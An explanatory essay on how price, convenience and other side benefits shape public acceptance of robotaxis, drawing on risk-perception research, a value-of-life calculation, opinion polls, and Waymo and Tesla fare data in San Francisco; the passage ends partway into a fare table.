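# Convenience, price and public acceptance of risky autonomous AI

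## How benefits change the way people judge risks

Public acceptance of a risky technology depends on both its dangers and its benefits, such as speed, low prices and convenience. Engineers, psychologists and economists have studied this trade-off since the late 1960s, at first for cars, mines and nuclear power. They have disagreed about how much extra risk people will tolerate for extra benefit, and about whether the benefit also changes how large the risk seems. The same questions now arise for AI systems that act with little human supervision. A familiar example is the robotaxi, a taxi driven by software, with or without a human monitor on board.

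Suppose a woman chooses a robotaxi because it costs three dollars less than a car with a human driver and she will have the cabin to herself. She might make the same choice whether she thinks the robotaxi is safer than a human driver, thinks it is more dangerous but still worth it at the price, or hasn't thought about crashes at all. The company or a regulator could therefore be wrong to count her ride as a sign of confidence in its safety.

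Acceptance here means using a system or not opposing its use. Public support for allowing the system is separate, since a person can ride in robotaxis and still vote to ban them. Some researchers define acceptance more narrowly. In *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors*, Biały, Elliot and Meckin (2025) reviewed 251 studies of public attitudes to AI and used "acceptance" only for people's willingness to use it, separate from their perceptions, attitudes and trust. Side benefits are things a system offers apart from safety, such as price, privacy, comfort and saved time.

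Perceived risk is how likely and how severe a person thinks a harm is, whether or not the evidence supports that belief. A judgment of risk is calibrated when it rises and falls with the measured risk. A rider can be calibrated without knowing any figures, as long as she grows warier when a fleet's crash record gets worse and relaxes when it improves. A rider who feels equally safe with a good fleet and a bad one is not calibrated, even if she is right about the good one.

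### Four explanations of a yes

The rider may have made an *informed trade*, meaning she judged the risk about correctly and accepted it because the benefit was worth more to her. In that case, showing her the crash figures would change nothing, because they would roughly match what she already believed.

Or liking the ride may have lowered her estimate of the danger. This is a *shifted estimate*. The low fare then affects her decision twice, as money saved and, without her noticing, as a reason to think the car is safe.

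In a case of *unexamined risk*, a person accepts a system without any real estimate of the risk. She did not consider it or had no way to learn it, perhaps because nobody had published the figures. In a case of *resignation*, she may think the exchange is a bad one but accept it anyway because refusing seems useless or too burdensome. Someone whose only late bus has stopped running may ride in a driverless car out of resignation.

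An experiment that changes the benefit and leaves the risk alone would best distinguish an informed trade from a shifted estimate of the risk. A company could cut fares for a random half of its customers and ask all of them how safe the cars are. People making an informed trade would give the same answer at either price. If customers with the lower fare gave a lower estimate of the risk, the fare would have shifted it. To detect unexamined risk, a researcher can ask people what they know, give them the crash record and see whether they act differently. To detect resignation, a researcher can see what people do when refusing becomes easier. If they leave as soon as an equally cheap and convenient alternative appears, their earlier use was little evidence that they thought the terms fair.

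Comparing riders with non-riders gives much weaker evidence that benefits change how people judge risks. If riders rate robotaxis as safer, experience may have taught them something true, or a pleasant trip may have coloured their judgment. People who already trusted the cars may also have been more likely to try them. This would be a selection effect, a difference between users and non-users that existed before use.

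### Reading acceptable risk from behaviour

In 1969 the American engineer Chauncey Starr argued in *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* that society had reached acceptable balances between the benefits of technology and its costs by trial, error and correction. If he was right, people's behaviour is enough to show how much risk they accept in return for a benefit, and accident statistics record that risk. Economists call this kind of evidence revealed preference, because an observer infers what people value from what they choose.

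Starr compared miners' accident rates with their wages, and for a range of other activities he estimated both the risk of death and the benefit in dollars. He concluded that the public seemed willing to accept voluntary risks roughly a thousand times greater than involuntary ones. People seemed to use the death rate from disease as a yardstick for judging other risks. The risk they accepted also seemed to grow with about the third power of the benefit, so they would tolerate about eight times the risk for twice the benefit.

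Other writers soon quoted Starr's results as something close to laws, but Otway and Cohen (1975), in *Revealed Preferences*, could not reproduce them from his data. A miner's wage pays for labour as well as danger, so they subtracted two dollars an hour for the labour, and the third-power curve became nearly a straight line. For voluntary activities, they found that risk rose with the 1.8th power of benefit. Starr's involuntary curve rested on four points (motor vehicles, commercial aviation, electric power and natural hazards). He had assigned no benefit to natural hazards, so that point's position on the chart was arbitrary. Without it, the other three points gave roughly a sixth power. The fitted curves for voluntary and involuntary risk crossed, so there was no single ratio between them, and Otway and Cohen called any such number speculative.

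Starr's benefit estimates were also uncertain. He put the benefit of electricity at about $1,000 per person by estimating how much national income would be lost without it. Otway and Cohen showed that an equally reasonable method, based on utility sales, gives about $100. Starr had attached caveats to his results and did not insist on the exact numbers. Otway and Cohen agreed that some personal control over the outcome and the chance to avoid exposure matter a good deal to whether people accept a risk, but they disputed his claim that people accept voluntary risks about 1,000 times greater than involuntary ones.

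Starr's critics had a deeper objection that better data would not remove. Death records show the actual level of risk, but people act on the level they perceive, which nobody recorded. People who drove without knowing the danger would leave the same statistics as people who had weighed the danger and chosen speed. Starr's method therefore assumes that people made an informed trade and cannot test whether they did.

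### Asking people directly

Researchers can instead ask people what they would choose or allow, which gives evidence known as stated preference. Most research on attitudes to AI still depends on such evidence, and nearly 60 per cent of the studies that Biały and colleagues reviewed used surveys. *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (Fischhoff, Slovic, Lichtenstein and colleagues, 1978), the early landmark in the study of risk, put Starr's question to seventy-six people from the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation.

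The participants judged thirty activities and technologies, including motor vehicles, smoking, vaccinations and nuclear power. Some rated the benefit of each to society, and others rated the risk of dying from it. They gave the lowest item a score of 10 and scored the rest relative to it, so an item with twice the benefit or risk got a 20. All of them then said whether the current risk of each item was acceptable and, if not, how many times safer it would have to be. They could also say that an item could become several times riskier before anyone needed to act. Dividing the perceived risk by this factor gives an acceptable level of risk.

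Participants thought that half of the risks should be lower and only 40 per cent were about right. This is hard to reconcile with Starr's idea that society has already found an acceptable balance between risks and benefits. But the results partly supported Starr, because people accepted somewhat more risk where they saw more benefit. The correlation between acceptable risk and perceived benefit (where 0 is no relation and 1 is a perfect one) was 0.42 among participants who had rated risks and 0.31 among those who had rated benefits.

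Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016), in *What Makes Risk Acceptable?*, did not find that modest link when they gave the same tasks to 75 Americans recruited online in 2013. The correlations between benefit and acceptable risk were −0.19 and −0.12, neither distinguishable from zero, although participants ranked the thirty risks, and especially their benefits, much as people had 35 years earlier. Participants now called two thirds of the risks acceptable as they stood. Handguns had the highest perceived risk, a score of 77, yet people on average wanted almost no change. Motor vehicles scored 50, and those who had rated risks wanted them nearly eight times safer. Fox-Glassman and Weber suggest that many of the thirty risks had fallen since the 1970s, and that people now think science understands them well. Their sample was small and more mixed than the original one, so the result is better evidence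 that the link is fragile than that it never existed.

Both studies also bear on what people mean by "risky". When Fischhoff and colleagues asked about nine further qualities of each hazard, such as whether people take it on voluntarily, can control it or dread it, the answers fell into two clusters: dread, and how new and poorly understood the hazard seemed. In the 2013 answers, nuclear power scored 5.28 out of 7 for dread and motor vehicles 2.56, although cars kill far more people. A rider who calls a robotaxi risky may therefore mean partly that it is new and that she cannot steer it, which crash statistics do not measure.

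### The affect heuristic

In both of these thirty-item studies, different people rated risks and benefits, and an item's average risk rating had no clear relation to its average benefit rating. When the same person rates both, she often rates the things she considers more beneficial as less risky. The difference in design may explain the contrast. Alhakami and Slovic (1994), in *A Psychological Study of the Inverse Relationship Between Perceived Risk and Perceived Benefit*, traced this pattern to a person's overall evaluation of the activity. People who liked an activity tended to judge its risks low and its benefits high, and people who disliked it did the opposite.

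The inverse relationship between perceived risk and perceived benefit is odd because, among the technologies in use, actual risk and benefit probably rise together, if anything. Useful technologies may be safe or dangerous, but those that are both useless and dangerous tend to get banned. *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits* (Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues, 2000) proposed that people derive both judgments from a general good or bad feeling about the thing. A correlation alone could not establish this, because people asked about risk might have answered with the net balance of risk and benefit, which would produce the same correlation.

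In one of two experiments, Finucane and colleagues asked 54 psychology students in Western Australia to rate the risks and benefits of 23 hazards on seven-point scales. About half of the students had only 5.2 seconds for each rating. Time pressure leaves less room for analysis, so a mental shortcut should have a stronger effect. For each hazard, the researchers correlated risk and benefit ratings across the students. The average correlation was −0.37 under time pressure and −0.12 without it. The gap was much larger for alcoholic drinks, at −0.71 against 0.07. When the researchers instead correlated each student's ratings across the hazards, the difference was smaller, at −0.45 against −0.33, and on the edge of statistical significance.

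The other experiment is closer to the robotaxi rider's situation. Students at the University of Oregon rated the risks and benefits of nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives on ten-point scales, read a short text about each, and rated them again. Each student's texts dealt only with benefits or only with risks, and argued that these were either high or low. After a text about the good safety record of nuclear power, the average rating of its risk fell from 7.48 to 6.61, and the rating of its benefits rose from 5.25 to 6.02, although the text had not mentioned benefits. The texts changed the rating they addressed in the intended direction only half the time. When they did, the other rating moved in the opposite direction, as predicted, in 45 per cent of cases, did not change in 31 per cent, and moved in the same direction in 23 per cent.

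*Risky Therefore Not Beneficial* (Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues, 2022) tested this patchy effect in a larger, preregistered study. It used the same texts with 1,552 people in the United States and Britain and excluded those who had guessed the hypothesis. Reading that a technology was highly beneficial lowered its perceived risk by about 0.6 points on the ten-point scale, and reading that it was very risky lowered its perceived benefit by about 1.0. But reading that a technology had little benefit did not make people think it riskier. The study therefore supports only half of the idea that benefits shift people's estimates of risk, since an attractive benefit can make a danger look smaller but losing that benefit need not make the danger look larger again.

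Efendic and colleagues caution that neither they nor Finucane and colleagues showed that feeling is the reason a change in perceived risk or benefit affects the other, and that more deliberate inference could also produce the effect. They mention an earlier study that found no inverse relation between the two, and they did not repeat the time-pressure experiment.

These texts also differ from a taxi fare because they described energy supplies and national prosperity and did not offer the students a discount. A drop of 0.6 points can't be converted into a probability of death, so we can't tell from the ratings whether the shift is large enough to change what anyone does. That depends on how evenly balanced the choice was to begin with.

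### A simple rule for accepting a risk

A rule makes it possible to see how close. A person accepts a risk if the benefit exceeds the perceived risk times the value of avoiding the harm:

accept if B > p × V

Here B is the benefit in dollars, p is the chance of death as the person perceives it, and V is the value she places on avoiding a death. Psychologists use a similar model, described by Fox-Glassman and Weber, in which a person's willingness to take a risk equals the perceived benefit minus the perceived risk, with the risk weighted by how strongly she dislikes it.

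V is what economists call the value of a statistical life, a narrower idea than the price of a particular person's life. If 100,000 people each pay $142 to remove a one-in-100,000 chance of death, together they pay $14.2 million to prevent one expected death, though nobody knows whose. The U.S. Department of Transportation uses the $14.2 million figure for analyses with a base year of 2025. Economists often estimate such values from the extra pay that workers receive for dangerous jobs, so the rule still uses part of Starr's method.

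For the risk, NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic* (2026), from the federal road-safety agency, gives 1.10 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles in 2025, down from 1.19 the year before. A five-mile trip then works out as follows:

5 × 1.10 ÷ 100,000,000 = 0.000000055, or about one chance in 18 million

0.000000055 × $14,200,000 = $0.78

The risk of death on an ordinary five-mile car trip is worth about 78 cents. The National Safety Council's *Traffic Fatalities Down Slightly in First Half of 2026* gives a higher rate for those six months, 1.12 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles, which would raise the figure to 80 cents.

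If the robotaxi were twice as dangerous as an ordinary car and the rider knew it, the extra risk would cost her another 78 cents. With a three-dollar discount, she would still come out $2.22 ahead by her own reckoning, so she should take the ride. The discount would cover any risk up to almost five times the ordinary one. Taking the ride therefore doesn't prove that she has misjudged the danger or that she thinks the car is safe. Actual robotaxi fares and crash rates are separate questions of fact.

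The same calculation shows when underestimating a risk would do harm. At twice the ordinary risk, a rider who judges the danger accurately and a rider who underestimates it because the fare is low will both get in, so an observer cannot tell them apart. If the car were ten times as dangerous, the extra risk would be worth about $7.03, and the accurate rider would refuse a three-dollar discount. A rider whom the low fare had led to think the car only three times as dangerous would value the extra risk at $1.56 and accept. Bias therefore rarely changes the choice on short trips with small risks. It matters when the danger is many times larger than people suppose, which is most likely with a new system that has a short record.

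V also differs between people. The department's figure is an average for judging public projects. A rider with little money may reasonably give up less money for a small gain in safety, so the same discount outweighs a larger risk for her than for a richer rider. Two people can therefore agree on how dangerous the car is and still choose differently, which is another reason a choice alone is weak evidence of perceived risk.

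The 78-cent cost of the ordinary risk is a rough estimate. The death rate behind it counts everyone killed in traffic crashes, including pedestrians, cyclists and people in other cars, so the rider's own share is smaller. If half of those killed were in her position, her share would be 39 cents. The rate also averages over motorways and city streets, and over drunk and sober drivers, so the risk of a slow ride across town may be very different. The estimate also leaves out injuries, which would raise it. Even if they tripled it to $2.34, the three-dollar discount would still be more than the added cost of doubling the risk.

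The rule also leaves out third-party risk, the danger to people who neither chose the robotaxi nor gain from it. If the risk were split evenly, 39 of the 78 cents would fall on other people, and a rider who follows the rule would have no reason to count them. Only the rider gets the discount, so her acceptance, however well informed, covers only her own share of the risk. Whether it can count as consent for anyone else is an ethical question that the calculation doesn't address.

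## What surveys say about price, safety and driverless taxis

By the calculation above, a three-dollar discount should persuade a rider to take a robotaxi even if it were twice as dangerous as an ordinary car. Few Americans tell pollsters they would accept such an offer. Most also say a human driver is safer, although the crash record of Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, suggests the opposite. Yet Waymo was giving nearly half a million paid rides a week by January 2026. This is partly because the people who answer surveys are not the people who ride, and partly because what people say about robotaxis is a poor guide to what they do when one is available.

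### Riders and everyone else

In February 2026 the Pew Research Center asked 5,119 US adults how comfortable they would be riding in a driverless car. Seven per cent said they would be extremely or very comfortable, 16 per cent somewhat comfortable, and 71 per cent not too or not at all comfortable. Only 5 per cent had ever ridden in one (Bishop, 2026, *5% of Americans say they’ve ridden in a driverless car*). Among those who had, 40 per cent were extremely or very comfortable, compared with 5 per cent of those who had not.

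The Transportation Heartbeat of America survey questioned 8,567 adults in February and March and found a similarly large gap. *America meets the self-driving car*, by Batur and Pendyala, reports that 7 per cent had ridden in a self-driving car. Of these, 72 per cent said they would feel comfortable riding alone, compared with 21 per cent of everyone else. The 72 per cent is not directly comparable with Pew's 40 per cent, because it includes people who were "somewhat" comfortable and Pew's figure does not. With "somewhat" answers included, Pew's figure for all adults is 23 per cent, close to the 25 per cent in the larger Heartbeat survey.

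A selection effect could produce almost exactly the survey's figures even if no ride changed anybody's mind. Suppose that 250 of 1,000 adults were comfortable with the idea from the start, and that 50 of them try a robotaxi, as do 20 of the 750 who were uncomfortable. The 70 riders make up 7 per cent of the total, and 50 of them, or 71 per cent, are comfortable. Among the 930 who never rode, 200 are comfortable, or 22 per cent.

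For this to happen, comfortable people would have to be about seven and a half times as likely to try the car. That is plausible, because some groups ride far more than others for reasons that have little to do with what people learn from riding. Batur and Pendyala found that adults aged 25 to 44 were more than ten times as likely to have ridden as those over 65, and that people with graduate degrees were nearly six times as likely as those with some college education. The USC Schaeffer Center's *Rise of the Machines* (2026) also found that riders in Los Angeles County were younger and more often had degrees, even after allowing for household income.

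The same figures could arise if riders started out as nervous as everyone else and half of them changed their minds during the ride. Surveys that question each person only once cannot distinguish between these explanations. Pollsters would have to question the same people before and after a ride, or offer free rides to a random half of those who wanted one.

Even if riders really did change their minds, that would not show they had become better judges of the danger. On the earlier estimate, an ordinary five-mile car trip carries about a one in 18 million chance of a death. A car ten times as dangerous would still finish nearly every trip without incident. A passenger can learn from ten smooth rides that the car stops at red lights and brakes gently, which is useful, but she learns almost nothing about the risk of a rare crash.

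Comparing places avoids part of the problem, since few people choose a city for its taxis. Kothari's *Americans Are Warming Up To Robotaxis* describes a poll of more than 3,000 consumers by the Electric Vehicle Intelligence Report, which tracks opinion about electric and self-driving cars. In areas that Waymo serves, 52 per cent thought robotaxis should be legal, against 34 per cent elsewhere. About 30 per cent of parents in those areas would let their children ride, against 12 per cent elsewhere. However, Waymo chose those cities, and their residents may have been friendlier to new technology before the cars came. The gap between areas is also smaller than the gap between riders and non-riders, as expected if selection explains some of the larger gap.

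In Batur and Pendyala's data, riders were about three times as likely as other people to trust AI-powered transport to be more reliable. But about three in four Americans wanted communities to have a say in how AI is used in transport, and riders wanted this as much as non-riders did. The same was true of wanting to be able to take manual control if something went wrong.

### Using a car and allowing it

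The Electric Vehicle Intelligence Report's question about legality measures public support, while Pew's question about comfort comes closer to measuring acceptance. In principle, support and acceptance could differ widely.

In British polls, the share of people willing to use driverless cars is close to the share who support allowing them. In January, the polling company YouGov (2026) asked 5,168 British adults whether fully driverless cars should be allowed on the roads, and 20 per cent said yes and 62 per cent said no. Asked whether they would be a passenger if the cars were allowed, 23 per cent of the same people were willing and 68 per cent were unwilling. In polling for the Greater London Authority, 29 per cent of Londoners supported introducing autonomous passenger vehicles, 42 per cent opposed it, and 29 per cent said they would probably use them.

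In YouGov's *Driverless Cars* (2026), a survey of 1,112 American citizens in early May, 31 per cent supported allowing driverless taxis in their own city or town and 51 per cent opposed it. Slightly more people, 36 per cent, had already ridden in a driverless car or said they would want to, but the margin of error was 3.9 points, so the difference could be chance. Seventy-one per cent wanted more regulation of driverless cars.

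In YouGov's *How do people in eight countries feel about self-driving cars*, from November 2026, Britons were the most wary of the eight, with 73 per cent uneasy about driverless cars. Their greatest fear was job losses, according to Jervis (2026) in *Brits lead the world in hating self-driving cars*, so even an excellent crash record would not address it.

*Public Comfort and Concern with Artificial Intelligence* (Bautista, Sparkman and Schapiro, 2026) uses interviews from 29 countries, collected between late 2022 and early 2026. People rated from 0 to 10 how comfortable they would be riding in a driverless car, and 57 per cent gave a score of 3 or lower. People in Japan and South Korea were more comfortable, and people in the Philippines were the least comfortable. But differences between countries accounted for only about 5 to 7 per cent of the variation on the three questions studied,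 which also covered jobs and robotic surgery. The rest was between people in the same country.

YouGov's *Tracking Waymo's appeal* (2026) showed Americans' impression of Waymo declining during the year while their willingness to consider using it grew. Under the affect heuristic, the two should have moved together. The changes may have occurred among different people, though. Someone in a city without the service may hear only about accidents, while someone in a newly served city starts to consider a ride because she can now book one.

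### What a discount does to the answer

In August 2025 YouGov asked 1,002 American adults which taxi they would choose if price and convenience were the same. Seventy-eight per cent chose the human driver and 9 per cent the driverless car. When YouGov put the question to 1,000 British adults, 85 per cent chose the human driver. These answers give a baseline for people's preferences when neither taxi is cheaper or more convenient.

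The Electric Vehicle Intelligence Report then asked about a discount. CoMotion's *Robotaxis’ public opinion problem* (2026), an April summary of the poll, reports that 19 per cent of Americans said a five-dollar price difference would make them choose the driverless cab, but some of them would have chosen it anyway. According to hi-tech.ua's *Robotaxis still not mainstream*, 12 per cent preferred the robotaxi and 56 per cent the human driver without the discount. When the robotaxi was cheaper, 19 per cent preferred it and 48 per cent the human driver, so the discount raised the robotaxi's share by about seven percentage points.

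At 78 cents for each multiple of the ordinary risk on a five-mile trip, five dollars makes up for a car more than seven times as dangerous as an ordinary one. If the 48 per cent were thinking only about crashes, they would have to believe driverless taxis are even more dangerous than that. Some may believe this, but others probably have objections other than crash risk.

In the poll, 53 per cent said they would never ride in a self-driving taxi, and 42 per cent still refused when told to assume that the cars were completely safe. Either those 42 per cent did not accept the assumption, which is easy to understand when it comes from a pollster, or safety wasn't their main objection. The result does not fit well with CoMotion's conclusion that robotaxis will have to be near-perfect to win people over. In YouGov's May survey, 59 per cent named job losses for drivers as a disadvantage of driverless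 taxis, the same share that named technical malfunctions. Nearly half named the lack of human assistance.

Industry Today's *Texans Weigh In* (2025) reports a much more favourable result, with 68 per cent of Texans saying they would try a robotaxi if it cost at least 20 per cent less than Uber or Lyft. The study came from Texas Law Dog, a law firm, and the article gives no sample size, dates or question wording, so the figure deserves no weight as an estimate. It does illustrate how asking about a discounted ride can raise the share of people who say yes.

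| What people were asked | Would take the driverless car | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Choose between the two taxis at the same price and convenience | 9% | YouGov, August 2025 |
| Choose between the two taxis, with no discount | 12% | hi-tech.ua |
| Choose between them when the robotaxi is $5 cheaper | 19% | CoMotion |
| Say whether they would want to ride, given the opportunity | 32%, plus 4% who already had | YouGov, May 2026 |
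| Say whether they would try one at 20% off (Texas) | 68% | Industry Today |

The three lowest figures come from questions that asked people to choose between a robotaxi and a human driver, while the higher ones come from questions about the robotaxi alone. Someone can want to try a driverless car once, out of curiosity, and still prefer a human driver for the trip home. A percentage discount may also sound more generous than it is when respondents have to imagine the fare. On a fifteen-dollar trip, 20 per cent is three dollars. For a company deciding what to charge, the forced choice is the more useful question.

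### Turning choices into dollars

Economists use stated-choice experiments to put a price on an aversion more carefully. They have people choose among several journeys that differ in many ways at once, then estimate from many such choices how much each feature mattered. This avoids asking people directly how much they care about having a driver.

A survey of New Yorkers from autumn 2017 is old but shows clearly how such surveys work. *Semi-Parametric Hierarchical Bayes Estimates of New Yorkers' Willingness to Pay* (2019) analysed answers from 1,507 adults, who each completed seven choice tasks. Every task offered Uber, its shared service UberPool, and the person's current way of travelling. The researchers described each option by its walking and waiting time, time in the vehicle, trip cost, parking cost, power source (petrol or electric), and whether the vehicle had a driver. In one task,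 the three options took 38, 50 and 48 minutes in the vehicle, with 6, 9 and 12 minutes of walking and waiting. These attributes changed from task to task, so a person might be offered a fast, expensive driverless car in one and a slow, cheap one in the next.

The analyst fits a model to the roughly 10,500 choices. Each option gets a score based on its attributes, and the option with the higher score is more likely to be chosen. In the simplest version, called a logit model, the natural logarithm of the odds of choosing one option over another equals the difference between their scores. The dollar value of a feature is its effect on the score divided by the effect of a one-dollar price cut.

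The Electric Vehicle Intelligence Report's two questions are enough for a rough demonstration, leaving out people who picked neither taxi:

without a discount: ln(12 ÷ 56) = −1.54

with $5 off: ln(19 ÷ 48) = −0.93

effect of one dollar: (1.54 − 0.93) ÷ 5 = 0.12

discount needed for an even split: 1.54 ÷ 0.12 ≈ $13

On these figures, the robotaxi would have to be about thirteen dollars cheaper before half of the people who chose a taxi chose the driverless one. This is an illustration, not a forecast, because it extrapolates the effect of a five-dollar discount to a much larger one and treats everyone as alike. Some people may refuse to ride at any discount, and proper studies allow for such differences. Still, a large figure is consistent with *Consumer Preferences for Ride Hailing* (2024), a choice experiment in which respondents needed large discounts to ride in driverless vehicles even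 when ride times were the same.

To put a dollar value on safety, the cards would need one more attribute. Suppose they also stated each car's deaths per 100 million miles, and each extra death lowered the score by 0.06. Dividing that by 0.12, the drop in score for each extra dollar of fare, gives 50 cents a ride. Over five miles, one more death per 100 million miles adds a one in 20 million risk of death, so people willing to pay 50 cents to avoid it would value a statistical life at $10 million, below the $14.2 million that the Department of Transportation uses.

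The New York tasks could not yield such a figure, because their only relevant attribute was whether there was a driver. A respondent who avoided the driverless option might have feared a crash, felt sorry for the driver, or wanted help with her bags, and the model would combine these reasons into one number. A respondent who underestimated the danger would also lower the number without anyone noticing. The dollar figure is therefore a price for what people imagine when they read "without driver". Economists can separate these influences by making more of them explicit. For instance, Yin and Cherchi (2022), in *Willingness to pay for automated taxis*, gave the taxis features that replace talking to a driver, such as changing the destination or chatting with an operator, and tested the effect of customer reviews. But stating a crash rate on a card works only if respondents believe it, and the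 fact that 42 per cent would refuse a perfectly safe taxi suggests that many may not.

### Fears, benefits and which of them decides

To find out whether perceived risk or perceived benefit matters more, researchers often ask people about both, ask whether they would be willing to ride, and see which answers predict willingness better. *Behavioral acceptance of automated vehicles* (2023) used a related method, a structural equation model, which uses several related answers to estimate attitudes that can't be observed directly. But the affect heuristic suggests that the two perceptions are not separate, so if a model finds that one matters much more, the reason may only be that people answered the questions about it more consistently.

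In YouGov's May survey, 65 per cent said a car driven by an average person was currently safer to ride in than a driverless car, 7 per cent said the driverless car was safer, 12 per cent saw no difference, and 15 per cent weren't sure. Yet 36 per cent had ridden in a driverless car or wanted to. Even if that group included everyone in the 7 per cent, at least four in five of its members did not think the driverless car was safer. They may have thought it equally safe, been unsure, or thought it less safe but worth riding in anyway. So a belief that driverless cars are safer cannot explain why most of them were willing to ride.

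Their reasons are probably closer to the advantages people chose from a list in a YouGov survey. No tipping came first, at 45 per cent, followed by availability at all hours (40) and no social interaction (34). A fifth chose lower cost, and 17 per cent chose fewer accidents, which came next to last. Counterpoint Research's *Robotaxis Users Counting on a Safer Autonomous Experience* (2025), a survey in the United States and China, also found convenience and personal space among the motives for riding, but people who had used robotaxis said safety needed the most improvement.

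By contrast, *Consumer Preferences for Ride Hailing* concluded that worries about safety and reluctance to share with strangers seemed to be the main reasons for the discounts its respondents demanded. Together, these results suggest that perceived risk matters more in keeping people out of robotaxis, and side benefits matter more in attracting those who ride. The evidence is loose because the surveys asked different questions of different samples, but this pattern would explain why price appears to have little effect on average across the whole public while a company can still fill its cars.

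"Safe" also means more than one thing to a passenger. In the Los Angeles survey of 1,280 residents, only 9 per cent rated autonomous vehicles safe or very safe from accidents, the lowest share for any form of transport. Uber and Lyft got 12 per cent, too close to count as a real difference. The order reversed for safety from harassment and crime, with 23 per cent for autonomous vehicles and 17 per cent for Uber and Lyft. Nearly all of that gap came from women, 21 per cent of whom rated the driverless service safe from harassment and crime, against 13 per cent for a car with a driver. A woman who books a robotaxi late at night may be carefully weighing the risk of harassment or crime rather than the risk of a crash. But in Kothari's account, 56 per cent of women in Waymo's areas worried more about the technology than about harassment or assault by a driver.

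Economic worries don't always go with refusal to ride, either. Wali and colleagues at the University of California San Diego analysed answers from 4,631 Americans on Pew's panel. KPBS's *UCSD study reveals public remains skeptical about driverless vehicles* (2026) reported that 85 per cent expected job losses and 62 per cent would not want to ride. HealthDay's *Most Americans Say They Don't Trust Driverless Cars* (2026) noted that the survey dates from late 2021, so it describes opinion before most Americans could have hailed a robotaxi. People with more education and income were more willing to ride, but also more likely to expect the cars to cost jobs and widen inequality. They seem to have judged their own convenience separately from the effects on society.

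### How safe the cars would have to be

Some researchers have asked how much safer than a human driver a self-driving car must be before people accept it. *Community Driving-Safety Deterioration as a Push Factor for Public Endorsement* (2026), a study of why people come to endorse AI driving, draws on Liu and colleagues, who argued that being as safe as a human driver is far from enough, and on Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan, who looked for the psychological mechanisms behind what they called extreme safety demands.

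One likely explanation is that people compare the machine with themselves. In YouGov's survey, 72 per cent of respondents thought they were safer than a driverless car, and 65 per cent thought an average person was. But the gap is small and most respondents rated even the average person safer than the car, so confidence in their own skill can't be the whole explanation. People also want ordinary cars to be much safer, as the 2013 repeat of the thirty-item study showed.

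Waymo's record against these demands is better than most people seem to know. Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) reports a four-city comparison by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body. Waymo's cars had 68 per cent fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers and 81 per cent fewer injury crashes, making them roughly three and five times as safe on those measures. That already satisfies people who ask only that driverless cars be as safe as human drivers, though no fleet will satisfy those who want a car that never crashes.

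The pollsters above asked hypothetical questions about safety but did not show people the crash record and measure whether their answers changed. In one poll, the share who refused to ride fell from 53 per cent to 42 when respondents were asked to assume perfect safety. That drop is a rough upper limit on what information alone could do in that sample, since no honest crash figure would show perfect safety. Texas Law Dog reported that 55 per cent would be more likely to ride after seeing favourable crash comparisons, but people are poor at predicting what would persuade them, and that poll is no more trustworthy on this question than on price.

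### Opinion against the record

Public opinion of driverless cars seems to be improving slowly. *Adopting AI* (2023) found that US support for autonomous vehicles barely changed between surveys in 2018 and 2020. In May 2026, 38 per cent of YouGov's respondents thought driverless cars had become safer over the past five years, while 22 per cent thought they had become less safe. YouGov's *How do Londoners feel about self-driving cars?* found that in November 2026 Londoners mostly felt uncomfortable with self-driving cars but tended to expect them to be as safe as human-driven ones one day. But more than nine times as many Americans thought an average human driver was currently safer than a driverless car as thought the reverse, and more expected widespread driverless cars to increase road deaths and injuries (34 per cent) than to reduce them (21 per cent).

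Some of this result is a reasonable response to a vague question. YouGov asked about "a driverless car", not Waymo, so respondents may have been thinking of another company with a shorter record, or of their own snowy towns, where a record from four cities doesn't settle how the cars would do. They may also have been thinking of deaths, which are too rare to compare as firmly as ordinary crashes. Even so, a split of 65 to 7 seems unlikely among people who knew the figures.

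The way crashes are reported to the public may add to the fear. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* explains that around half of all crashes go unreported, while self-driving companies had to report even minor scrapes until the rules changed in 2025. The institute's researchers had to clean up the data before they could compare Waymo's cars with human drivers, but a newspaper reader who sees a raw count of robotaxi incidents gets no such correction.

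The public mostly overestimates the danger of driverless taxis, at least for the fleet with the best evidence. So when a low fare or a private cabin attracts someone who would otherwise have been too afraid to ride, her choice fits the crash figures better, even if she never looks at them. But she would have ridden for the same benefits if the fleet had been much more dangerous, because her reasons for riding had nothing to do with its safety.

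## Waymo and Tesla in the San Francisco Bay Area

If safety has little to do with why people ride, a fleet with a short or hidden crash record should fill its cars as easily as one with a long, good record, if its fares are low enough. The San Francisco Bay Area comes close to testing this. Waymo charges more there than Uber and Lyft and publishes crash figures for hundreds of millions of miles. Tesla entered the market in 2025 at about half the price of its rivals, with a short crash record, part of which it withheld.

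The test has a serious flaw. Tesla has no permission to run driverless taxis in California, so a human monitor travels in each car. According to DSHR's Blog (2026), Tesla told the state's utilities regulator in February 2026 that its service relied on these in-car drivers and on remote operators in the United States. Tesla argued that this made its service more reliable than Waymo's, whose cars had stalled in a San Francisco blackout two months earlier. Tesla's customers therefore give up the privacy that attracts many people to Waymo, and they accept the risk of a supervised car, not a driverless one.

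### What the rides cost

The best fare figures come from Obi, a commercial app that compares ride-hailing prices and waiting times. Obi benefits when people believe that comparing prices saves money, but its figures are specific and several news outlets have reported them in detail.

Between 25 March and 25 April 2025, Obi collected nearly 90,000 price offers in San Francisco from Waymo, UberX and Lyft's standard service, and compared requests for the same times and routes. CleanTechnica (2025) reported average prices of $20.43 for Waymo, $15.58 for Uber and $14.44 for Lyft. On average, Waymo cost 31 per cent more than Uber and 41 per cent more than Lyft.

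Obi repeated the exercise from 27 November 2025 to 1 January 2026, this time including Tesla and the South Bay. Axios' *Tesla's robotaxis win on price, lose on wait times* gives the new averages as $19.69 for Waymo, $17.47 for Uber, $15.47 for Lyft and $8.17 for Tesla. The medians in the company's announcement, Obi (2026), are lower but rank the services in the same order, at $17.25, $14.94, $12.99 and $7.39. Rani Molla of Sherwood News pointed out that the data came from simulated ride requests, so they show the prices each service quoted, not how many people paid them. Molla also reported that Tesla's customers waited nearly 16 minutes on average, against three to six minutes for the other services.

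In April 2026, Obi (2026) reported that average fares in San Francisco had risen since December by 41 per cent at Tesla, 18 per cent at Waymo, 12 per cent at Lyft and 5 per cent at Uber. Obi published percentages, so the last column below is calculated by applying them to the winter averages.

| Service | March–April 2025 | November 2025–January 2026 | March–April 2026 (estimated) |
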